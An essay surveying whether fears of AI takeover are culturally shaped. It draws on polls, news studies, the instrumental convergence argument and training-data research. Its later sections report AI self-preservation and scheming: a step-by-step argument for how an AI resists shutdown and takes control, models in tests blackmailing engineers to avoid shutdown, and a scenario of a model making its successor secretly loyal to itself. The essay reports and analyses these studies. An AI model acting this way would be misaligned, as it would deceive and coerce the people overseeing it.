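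Mitchell and Chaudhury's charge about motives is weaker. One of their targets is the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested in 2008 that refuges against extinction might include hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since survivors would have to start again without industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour for the sake of whiteness. Hanson replies in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire the foragers and farmers with their consent, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. The passage they quote supports him, since it mentions no force. But his reply doesn't address whether writers on extinction overlook earlier catastrophes.

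A more general reply is that extinction differs in kind from conquest because it leaves nobody who could recover. Woodard (2025), in *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life*, describes a version of this distinction from Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk*. People can live through the end of their own world or watch another world end, but nobody can experience being extinct. After conquest, survivors may revive a language, as Hawaiians have done in immersion schools, or win back land. Extinction would end those efforts too, so colonised peoples have as much reason as anyone to prevent it.

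The distinction is sound for humanity as a whole, but it can make other losses look small. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers only dangers that are both global and terminal. This excludes genocide, even though a people whose last members die cannot recover either. Theriault and Mitchell (2020), in *Extinction*, object to writing about humanity as a single victim without asking who is dying and who is responsible. Preventing extinction doesn't require ignoring those questions, but a government could address either and neglect the other.

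Critics of colonialism disagree about whether to give up talk of the end of the world. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among those who consider such talk politically dangerous, but notes that other theorists have begun to defend it. Indigenous novelists have written post-apocalyptic fiction since at least Gerald Vizenor's *Darkness in Saint Louis: Bearheart* (1978).

The reply also applies only to takeovers that kill everyone. In *Colossus*, people survive under rulers they did not choose and cannot remove. That is much closer to conquest than to extinction, and peoples who have lived under colonial rule know more about conquest than most forecasters do.

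## What surveys find about fear of AI in different countries

International pollsters have rarely asked people whether they fear an AI takeover. They have asked about robots in the home, stories about armed machines, and the growing use of AI in daily life. Respondents in the same country can seem fearful about one of these subjects and relaxed about another.

### Attitudes to robots in seven countries

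Researchers compared national attitudes to robots well before chatbots became common. One of their tools was a Japanese questionnaire, the *Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale* (Nomura, Suzuki and colleagues, 2006). People rate its 14 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six are mostly about contact with robots, such as feeling nervous when standing in front of one. Five are about robots' influence on society, and three are about feeling at ease with robots, including robots that have emotions. Researchers reverse the scores for those three, so a higher average always means a more negative attitude.

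Only one statement, "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots," comes close to describing a takeover. Someone could agree with this prediction without fearing it. They might look forward to such a future, or take "dominated" to mean only that robots will be everywhere. Researchers also average responses to this statement with responses to the other four about society, which include worries about depending on robots too much and about their influence on children. An anxious parent could therefore score high without ever having imagined robots ruling people.

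Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave the scale to 467 people from seven countries. These are the average scores, with 3 as the midpoint:

| Country | People | Contact with robots | Influence on society | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
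| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Americans were the least negative about contact with robots and about their influence on society. The Japanese were the most negative about emotions, and Bartneck and colleagues conclude that, contrary to popular belief, the Japanese do not simply love robots. Japan's scores are unremarkable, though many writers have since cited them as a surprise. On influence over society, which includes the statement about domination, Japan had the third-lowest average of the seven. In pairwise comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between Japanese and Americans on any of the three measures. The survey is good evidence that Japan is not uniquely fond of robots, but it does not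 show that the Japanese dislike robots more than Americans do.

The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. The researchers recruited 237 people through universities and the other 230 through online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Fans were more positive on all three measures, and their share varied by country. They made up 81 of the 135 Japanese respondents, but only 41 of the 109 Germans and 5 of the 21 Mexicans. The researchers warn that the Mexican sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

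A table that separates Aibo fans from other people should show how much this matters, but its labels appear to be wrong in the version of the article posted online. As printed, the table shows fans as more negative than other people, which contradicts the text, and its figures do not match the national averages. They do match if one reads the rows country by country and swaps the two column headings. On that reading, the Japanese at universities averaged 3.17 for influence on society and the Americans at universities 2.40, while fans in both countries averaged 2.27. The whole difference between the two countries on this measure would then come from the 54 Japanese and 22 Americans at universities. These figures remain uncertain until checked against the published journal article.

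Among the fan-site respondents, the 144 who had played with an Aibo robot dog were less negative about contact with robots and about robots' influence on society than those who had not. Owning one made no further difference. Playing with an Aibo may reassure people, or people who already like robots may be more likely to play with one. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that the Japanese may be wary because they see more robots, in life and in the media, and so know their shortcomings. That is hard to reconcile with their finding about people who had played with an Aibo.

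### Comparing Japan with the United States and Britain

The comparison of Japanese and American university staff, which traced robot adoption to history and policy rather than attitudes, also used implicit measures because people may not know or admit what they feel about robots. These measures infer what people associate with robots from how they perform a task, typically how quickly they sort words or pictures.

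The Japanese staff reported much more experience with robots, yet both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans. The Americans said that people were more threatening than robots, but on the implicit measures both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. This mismatch is a reason not to take stated opinions at face value. It doesn't show that either group feared a robot revolt, because someone might connect robots with weapons after reading about military drones. The study also sampled staff at only two universities, so its results can't represent Japan and the United States as a whole.

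Two comparisons of Japan and the United Kingdom give opposite results, although three researchers worked on both. *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, by Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, asked 335 people to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread and what they wanted such robots to do. British respondents were less negative overall than Japanese respondents. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, used an online questionnaire with set statements and found British respondents more negative.

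The form of the questions could explain the reversal. Someone who writes freely about humanoid robots may think of a helper in a care home, while a list of statements about possible harms brings those harms to mind. The researchers may also have reached different kinds of people. Whether the Japanese appear more or less afraid of robots than the British seems to depend on the method. The online survey also found no link between people's views of humanoid robots and their religious commitment, which fits poorly with explanations of Japanese attitudes based on Shinto and Buddhism.

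In the open-ended survey, the British were less negative overall, but they did not want robots to do work that requires human qualities. Syrdal and colleagues give empathy, caring and independent decision-making as examples. The last of these is directly relevant to fears of AI takeover, because in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" and in *AI 2027*, people lose power by letting machines make decisions for them.

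### Who knows the story of an AI uprising

Bode and colleagues asked people in France, India, Japan and the United States whether they knew stories of machine rebellion, something that surveys of attitudes to robots do not measure. The polling company YouGov questioned 508 to 511 adults in each country in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

The researchers were interested in weaponised AI, so they kept only four of Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears and rewrote them with weapons in mind. In their versions, the dominance story is that AI will produce smarter weapons, which can attack or protect people. The uprising story is that "a malevolent super-intelligence" will surpass people in power and topple its makers. The alienation story is about what it means to be human, and the gratification story is about machines as friends, guardians and servants.

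Bode and colleagues' description of an uprising rules out a gentle transfer of power, so it is much closer to a takeover than the mild wording of the earlier British survey. They asked whether respondents knew this type of story and which type had most influenced their thinking about AI, but not how likely or frightening they found an uprising.

Most people in all four countries knew the stories. The dominance story was the best known and the gratification story the least. Indians and Americans were the most familiar with the four types overall, while Japanese respondents were much more likely to say they were unsure. Respondents in every country also associated an uprising with American films such as *The Terminator*, which supports the claim that Hollywood's stories about AI have spread far beyond English-speaking countries.

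The stories' influence varied much more. Dominance was the most influential story in all four countries, and uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. When asked which story had influenced them most, 34% of Japanese respondents said that none of the four had influenced them, compared with only 9% of Indian respondents. Many Japanese people therefore know the story of a machine uprising but don't think it has affected their views.

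This could mean that the story is less persuasive in Japan. It could also mean that Japanese respondents are less willing to say that fiction has changed their minds, or less sure what has. When Bode and colleagues asked whether the four stories left out anything important, 43% of the Japanese respondents said they didn't know. As the researchers acknowledge, people also find it hard to say which stories have shaped their opinions, so the answers show which influences people recognise rather than which ones affected them.

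When asked what the four types of story had missed, more than a quarter of Indian respondents named particular works, mostly films. Many named *Enthiran*, *2.0* or *Ra.One*. Japanese respondents more often mentioned anime or science fiction in general, though their answers also included *AI Amok*, translated literally as "AI Collapse". Bode and colleagues had expected more references to local stories, especially in Japan, given its long tradition of robot fiction.

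Some respondents in every country surveyed expressed fear of losing control of AI. One Indian wrote that "one day robots will take over us instead of helping us". Several French respondents worried that people would lose control of what they had made, and a Japanese respondent had come to see AI as dangerous outside human control. These comments don't show how common the fear is in each country.

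Respondents, especially Americans, also feared that people would use AI for bad purposes. This worry appeared so often that Bode and colleagues treat it as a separate narrative. Many respondents also feared that AI would malfunction. In stories of misuse, the danger comes from a person who commands the machine, as it does with Professor Bohra in the Indian film *Enthiran* and the capitalists in the Soviet film *Loss of Sensation*. It is a little surprising that Americans worried so much about a plot found in Indian and Soviet films. Bode and colleagues conclude that the image of the Terminator may be less influential than many people assume.

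People can also oppose armed machines without being influenced by stories of AI rebellion. Few Japanese respondents said such stories had influenced them, but most of their comments on weaponised AI were negative, and some opposed war itself, in line with the country's pacifism since 1945. Bode and colleagues compare their results with Ipsos polls on autonomous weapons. In the 2020 poll, 59% of Japanese and 55% of Americans opposed such weapons, while 56% of Indians supported them. People may oppose these weapons because they fear war, accidents or an enemy, so the polls don't measure fear of AI takeover.

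### Worry about AI in daily life

Larger and more recent polls show how people feel about AI in general. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It covered 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. People said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentages for eight of the countries. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other three.

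| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

The United States and Italy had the largest shares of people mainly concerned about AI, and South Korea had the smallest. This partly fits the idea that Americans are anxious about AI and East Asians are not. But concern was almost as common in Brazil as in the United States, and the shares in Germany and Japan were within a percentage point of each other.

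Japan also looks less relaxed about AI when people who were equally concerned and excited are counted. There, 83% of adults were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 88% in the United States. Most Japanese adults had mixed feelings, and only 16% were mainly excited. The gap between the two countries is much larger in the share of adults who were more concerned than excited.

Another likely explanation for India's low figure is that many people had no opinion yet. About a quarter of Indian adults did not choose any of the three answers, and fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI. Unfamiliarity cannot explain Japan's result, since 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share among the 25 countries.

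Differences within a country can be wider than those between countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. That gap of 31 percentage points is larger than the 20-point gap between the most and least excited countries in the survey. Older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries, and women were more concerned than men in many countries.

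Pew asks about general worry, so a respondent who is mainly concerned could be thinking of a lost job, a faked video, a child who talks to a chatbot all evening or the end of humanity, and Pew counts all of these equally.

The annual surveys by Ipsos, an international polling company, have the same limitation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of AI, includes results from Ipsos's 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so people could agree with both. Across all the countries, 52% said products and services using AI made them nervous, and 59% said these products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Both shares had risen since the year before. In North America and Europe, nervousness was generally high and excitement low. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents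 were nervous.

India had the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country, 14 percentage points in a year, while its excitement rose by only two. In the next round, Ipsos's *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) found that 79% of Indians were excited about AI and 63% were nervous. Indians seem unworried in Pew's survey but both excited and nervous in Ipsos's. In South Korea, 74% told Ipsos they were excited, but only 22% told Pew they were more excited than concerned. The Korean results are compatible, since someone who is excited and equally concerned could be counted in Ipsos's 74% but not in Pew's 22%.

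Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) presents Ipsos data on eight statements about AI for each country, and Japan's rates of agreement are low across the set, including for the statement about being nervous. Japan is often described as pessimistic about AI because it has some of the lowest scores, but people who seldom agree that AI excites them or makes them nervous are hard to describe as either optimists or pessimists.

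English-speaking countries tend to be more nervous about AI. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 67% of Australians were nervous and only 36% were excited, while in New Zealand the figures were 65% and 40%. People in these countries have grown up with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but films are only one of several possible reasons for their worry. Another is how much they trust their governments. In the Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, and nearly half of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust in government may make people less worried, or people who like AI may see less need to doubt its regulators.

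### Fear that AI will take control

A 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First comes closer to measuring fear of takeover. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (2026) reports that just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI development ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries.

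The most common fears included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI and bad people misusing it. Many respondents described situations in which AI "takes control". These descriptions are much stronger evidence of a fear of takeover than answers to a general question about nervousness, because respondents said what worried them. By 2026, this fear was common in a sample that extended well beyond the West.

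GZERO Media's article does not show where fear of losing control of AI was most common, because it gives national results only for whether people thought AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, British and Germans, while Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Fear of losing control may not have followed the same order, since the article links pessimism in the richer countries especially to worries about office and entry-level jobs. A Nigerian could expect AI to bring prosperity and still fear losing control of it.

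Brazil also shows how much the results depend on the question. It is on the hopeful list, but in the 2025 Pew survey Brazilians were among the most concerned. They may worry about AI in daily life and still expect it to improve society overall, or their views may have changed in the year between the surveys.

China is missing from both the Public First and Pew surveys. Bode and colleagues planned to include China and Russia, but YouGov could not get legal approval from the authorities. But Ipsos found that 83% of its Chinese respondents were excited about AI in 2026, the highest share in its Asia-Pacific comparison. Ipsos also supplied Chinese data for 2025 to Stanford HAI, though the data may not appear in Ipsos's own published report.

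The Chinese evidence most relevant to takeover comes from a much narrower group, students at elite universities. In a survey of these students, misaligned AI came last among possible causes of human extinction. Leading Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng have warned about the dangers of AI, but their views are evidently a poor guide even to those of the country's best-educated students.

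Misaligned AI ranked last, but the students could still consider it a serious threat while thinking nuclear war more likely to end humanity. The question also covers only extinction, not takeover in general. Students at elite universities, who may expect to work in technology or government, are not typical of Chinese adults.

### Translation, answering habits and online samples

Even a direct question about takeover would be hard to ask in the same way everywhere. Bartneck and colleagues had the robot scale translated from Japanese into six languages, and the translators checked and revised their work by translating it back. Answers to the five statements about society were still less consistent with one another than in the original Japanese research, possibly because some statements meant different things to different groups. On a common measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect, the statements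 scored 0.78 in Japan and 0.66 across the seven countries. The university respondents also received no definition of a robot, so some may have pictured a factory arm and others a machine that looks human.

How people tend to answer surveys can also distort comparisons. Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers, which might explain some of the caution among their Japanese respondents. The same habit could make the Japanese seem wary of robots in one survey and relaxed about AI in another. On the robot scale, most national averages are below the midpoint, so a person who avoids strong disagreement will look more negative. In Pew's survey, a person who chooses the middle answer will look less worried because they aren't counted as mainly concerned.

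East Asian reserve is probably not the whole explanation. In the Pew survey, Germans chose the middle answer almost as often as the Japanese. Many people may choose it because they have mixed feelings. A Japanese respondent who says "I don't know" about autonomous weapons may also be giving a more accurate answer than an American who chooses a side.

How pollsters recruit people matters most in countries where many have little or no internet access. In India, Pew interviewed people face to face, while YouGov surveyed them online for Bode and colleagues, and only in English, which excludes most of the population. The Indians in the online survey were the most likely to say that a story about AI had shaped their views and rarely expressed uncertainty, whereas 35% of those Pew interviewed had heard or read nothing about AI.

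Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents to a 2025 online survey about AI at work were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. They may therefore use AI more and have heard more about it. Their answers are useful evidence about them, but labeling the results "Nigeria" attributes one group's views to the whole country.

Another, newer problem with online surveys is that some respondents don't write their own answers. When Bode and colleagues asked people how popular culture had influenced their views on regulating weaponised AI, 15% of the Indian answers were unusable. Some respondents had copied sentences from websites, and others appear to have had an AI system write their opinion.

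## Whether the dominance of takeover scenarios is an accident of culture

Polls have found people in many countries who fear losing control of AI, and audiences almost everywhere know Hollywood's films about machine uprisings. Some critics consider such fears culturally contingent, meaning that they would have been different or less prominent if they had arisen in another culture. These critics could mean that culture explains why people wrote takeover scenarios and why the scenarios spread, or that it has left gaps in the range of futures forecasters consider. They could also mean that a takeover is less likely than forecasters think, which requires much more evidence than the other two claims.

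### Origins, gaps and likelihood

The claim that takeover scenarios originate in culture is a historical one. It holds that forecasters drew on the stories and assumptions around them as well as on technical facts, and that people from another culture with the same facts would probably have written something else. Tlili (2025), of Beijing Normal University, makes a version of this claim in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which applies to AI the literary theory that each culture's monsters embody its anxieties and desires. On this view, the fear that machines will outthink people expresses doubts people already have about their own independence and judgement.

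Tlili interprets the fears without testing where they came from, and some of the history is hard to reconcile with the claim. A Japanese picture scroll showed household tools turning on their owners centuries before *R.U.R.*, and a Soviet author imagined metal crabs that consumed everything they could use. Tlili also warns that AI might overtake humans if people keep supplying it with data and neglect their own development, so he doesn't treat a cultural origin as a reason to relax.

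The claim about gaps instead requires that other traditions contain scenarios forecasters have overlooked, and that some of these are plausible enough to plan for. A reader could think *AI 2027* is an excellent forecast and still want someone to work out what happens when a foreign company runs a country's public services.

A critic who argues that a takeover is less likely because the fear of it comes from culture must also assume that people have no other good reason to expect one. Without that assumption, the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Suppose a village's favourite legend is about a great flood, and an engineer who grew up there finds a crack in the dam. The legend may explain why she inspected the dam, but it doesn't make the crack less dangerous.

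A belief's origin does matter when nothing else supports the belief. If a villager expects a flood only because of the legend, and the village would tell the legend whatever the state of the dam, he has no reason to expect a flood or to think the dam is safe. Someone who trusts machines only because she grew up with Doraemon likewise has no reason to trust them, so showing that a view comes from culture weakens unsupported calm as much as unsupported fear.

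Culture can also bias the debate by influencing which arguments researchers look for. If they look hard for arguments that AI will take over and seldom look for arguments that it won't, the published arguments will favor takeover even if each one is sound. A sensible reader would then be less confident and look for the missing arguments. Considering overlooked scenarios can also change the estimated chance of takeover, because the chances of all possible futures must add up to 100%. But some of those scenarios may themselves end in takeover, which could raise the estimate.

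### Cautionary stories in the news

Researchers can measure some of these cultural differences in news coverage. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared English-language journalism from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They searched 12 outlets for articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and found 48,201, including some about Air India. They then had GPT-4o list three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924 articles for which AI was one of the three. For comparison, they added 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region, bringing the total to 12,924.

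To identify the lesson each article conveyed, Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to state its moral in one sentence and then reduce that sentence to one, two or three keywords. A report about a chatbot that leaks medical records might become "privacy" and "responsibility". Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, they used eight versions of the instructions. Human readers checked a sample of 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, although the most common keywords ranked rather differently for the two models.

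The morals of North American articles about AI were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias than those of articles from the other regions, and less often about prosperity, progress, community and cooperation. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have at least one of the 13 keywords that Piper and Pearman classed as cautionary.

North American articles were also more negative. When Piper and Pearman controlled for whether the models had rated each article positive, neutral or negative, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points, which means about two-thirds of the original gap is associated with negative sentiment. The remaining gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper explains it. Piper and Pearman attribute the negativity to a general tendency in North American news,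 and the comparison articles support them. The table gives the estimated share of negative articles.

| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American journalists' articles about AI are less negative than their other articles, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were especially worried about AI. The gap in negativity between North America and the other regions is also about as wide for the comparison articles as for those about AI.

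However, the instructions to the models weaken this result. Piper and Pearman asked them to rate how each article portrayed AI, not how negative it was in general. An article that portrays AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for this rating may remove some of the concern about AI that they were trying to isolate, and the remaining 5.0 points may underestimate the caution that is specific to AI. AI was also not a main topic of any of the comparison articles, so the models may have rated their general tone instead.

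The cautionary keywords also cover much more than takeover, including fairness, transparency and trust, so an article about a biased hiring program counts as much as one about human extinction. North American coverage was most negative when it concerned politics, followed by media, entertainment and law, and more positive when it concerned health care and finance. Journalists were probably thinking more about elections and copyright than about AI takeover.

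The study covers only outlets that publish in English, so it cannot show what people read in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic. China is represented by the South China Morning Post, based in Hong Kong, and China Daily, a state-run newspaper aimed largely at foreigners. The Middle Eastern articles come from Al Jazeera's English service and two newspapers in the United Arab Emirates. Editors who write for foreign readers and investors may prefer stories of progress, and officials can discourage alarming articles about an industry they promote. Still, the outlets differ greatly despite their shared language, so English alone doesn't make AI news cautionary.

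### Laboratories, English and Hollywood

Takeover scenarios may dominate more because of where AI companies are than because of deep cultural beliefs. Many of the leading laboratories are in California and London. People who work there see new systems first, hear their colleagues' worries and write in English for one another. If this is the main explanation, similar warnings should appear wherever there are advanced laboratories. Leading Chinese scientists have given such warnings, which fits the prediction, but they also read English-language research and may have been influenced by it.

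Dong connects talk of existential risk with Silicon Valley's interests. She argues that in technology policy people usually identify a danger and then design rules to control it, but that with AI they first construct a story about risk and then deduce the technical threats from it. However, the best-known argument for takeover dates from 2008 and 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it can't have begun as a story that served those companies, though they may have helped it spread.

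Funders can also make some dangers more prominent by paying people to study them. The British government's AI Security Institute and the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), by Baines, Bostock and colleagues. The researchers tested whether developers can shape an AI system's motives. Such grants help explain why so much of this research comes from Britain and the United States, but they don't determine its findings. In this case, the researchers reported that a prominent safety method was fragile.

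Language affects which scenarios an international audience sees, since a forecast published only in Japanese will reach few readers abroad. Searching only in English can also make Western fears look more dominant than they are. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* concludes that most of the literature on fears of AI reflects Western views, but its author could search only in English. He might have reached the same conclusion even if Chinese or Portuguese authors had written just as much about such fears.

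Hollywood's reach explains why people in France, India and Japan associate a machine uprising with *The Terminator*. It is a weaker explanation for why anyone believes an uprising could happen, since many Japanese respondents knew the story but few said it had influenced them. It also explains little about recent forecasts, in which AIs take over more by deception than by open war. The scenarios experts write probably depend more on where the laboratories are than on Hollywood. Whether those scenarios are plausible depends on the arguments for them.

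### Instrumental convergence step by step

The central argument is instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent in 2008 and 2012. It distinguishes an agent's final goals, which the agent values for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that an observer can predict them without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. Applied to an AI system that runs an electricity grid and wants as few complaints as possible, the argument for takeover has five steps:

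1. The system has a final goal and chooses actions that it expects to further that goal.
2. Some conditions help with almost any goal. A system can achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and has more money, computers and knowledge.
3. The system therefore has a reason to bring those conditions about. It cannot prevent next year's complaints if the engineers switch it off this year.
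4. People can switch the system off, retrain it or use resources that it needs. If they want something different from what it wants, it has a reason to stop them from interfering.
5. If it can deceive or overpower people, and nothing else it values outweighs these reasons, it will take control.

No step in the argument refers to a culture or a story, and the argument applies equally to a system whose goal is to translate Tamil poetry or maintain a Shinto shrine. The system also doesn't need a grievance like the robots' in *R.U.R.* *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on Bostrom's version, states that "we do not need to show that the agent dislikes humans."

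Bostrom claims only that such instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He and Omohundro wrote little explicitly about power in their articles, and later researchers added it to the list. One of them, Joseph Carlsmith, considers power useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". But a system may benefit from some power without seeking so much that humanity permanently loses control, and the argument for takeover depends on systems seeking that much.

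Critics have concentrated on this difference. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose objection *The Veto Variable* discusses, found that randomly selected desires would bias agents towards certain choices but not guarantee them. Even if most possible agents had some reason to avoid being switched off, a particular one might not act on it. *The Veto Variable* accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its strength, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious threat to humanity's existence.

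*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as conditional on how capable a system is and how consistently it pursues its goals. It also considers the objection that agents with different goals may choose different means, so that their behaviour diverges as well as converges. Researchers therefore have to examine real systems, and the study examines OLMo-3, a language model that anyone can download. A second AI model scores OLMo-3's answers to six types of task for signs of instrumental convergence, at several points in OLMo-3's training.

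Any of these objections could make takeover less likely, because each identifies a step that may fail. None of them depends on where Omohundro and Bostrom lived or what films they had seen.

### The separate agent with one goal

An argument can rely on a culture's assumptions without mentioning that culture. Instrumental convergence starts with a separate individual that has settled goals and treats everything around it, including people, as a help or an obstacle. A critic could object that this is one tradition's picture of a rational person, close to the self-interested individual of economics textbooks. People who accept the Ubuntu idea that relationships make someone a person would be unlikely to choose such a being as their model of intelligence. Someone who follows the Lakota principle that relatives must give to one another might see it as a relative who takes without giving back.

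*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar objection from biology. It argues that takeover scenarios tend to treat an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser, whose overriding goal determines everything it does. Humans did not evolve to be like that, and have neither a single utility function (a formula that ranks every possible outcome) nor a separate part of the mind that contains their values.

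The best reply is that the argument for takeover is about the machines companies build, not human nature. Developers train AI systems by rewarding success at tasks, and companies sell agents that pursue an assignment for hours. If engineers build a machine according to a Western picture of rationality, that picture may describe the machine accurately wherever it is used.

The argument also doesn't require an AI system to have a single goal. People with different aims all benefit from being alive and having money, and a government whose departments quarrel will still defend its own existence. An AI system with a mixture of goals could have similar reasons to protect itself.

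The objection does weaken the last step of the argument, which assumes that nothing else the system values outweighs its reasons for taking control. The argument is weaker for a system that values its ties with people, because it would lose something by overpowering them and might accept being switched off for the sake of those ties. The idea's cultural origin doesn't settle whether developers can train such a system in practice.

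The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show that real systems can overstep the limits people set for them. But those systems had learned from text about disobedient machines, so it is unclear from these incidents how much of the behaviour came from instrumental reasoning and how much from imitating that text.

### Stories about AI as training data

Language models learn from internet text, including film plots, science fiction and research on AI systems that deceive their makers. A model that plays the part of an AI assistant might therefore behave as AI systems do in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, the popularity of takeover stories could make a takeover more likely, even if that popularity is an accident of culture.

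*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, suggested filtering "AI doom" material out of training data to prevent this. The first controlled experiment followed a few months later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, mostly on the same web text. They trained one version on ordinary text and another on text from which they had removed most writing about AI, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary text, such as news reports, research papers and science fiction passages. These documents depicted AI systems misbehaving in one version and behaving well in the other.

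They then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. An AI model had written the situations from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one, based on Agent-4, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. Nearly two-thirds of the situations were similar to ones covered in the artificial documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

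| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose the misaligned action less often, which supports the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening fiction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. Adding bad examples made little difference, and none in situations the documents did not cover. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect a small model guessing. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones.

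Companies give their models further training before release to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did the same, the model that had been trained on extra text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in later training if the model has already seen it. But misaligned examples had a lasting bad effect when the researchers added them later in the initial training.

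Anthropic connects fiction with blackmail by AI models. In earlier tests with invented scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude why* (2026) gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's later training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or it may have failed to remove something the model learned from the text it was first trained on. Anthropic now believes the second is largely responsible, partly because a small-scale repeat of the later training hardly changed the rate of misbehaviour.

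Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) went further in the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, and suggested that the model had most likely learned such behaviour "through science fiction stories". An Ars Technica article, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), quotes the passage. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after Anthropic trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

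This result shows that new stories and statements of values can improve a model's behaviour, but not that old stories caused the blackmail. Anthropic used both kinds of material together, so the stories may not account for all of the improvement. Internet text also contains many accounts of people who lie or threaten others to protect themselves, and a model could have learned blackmail from those.

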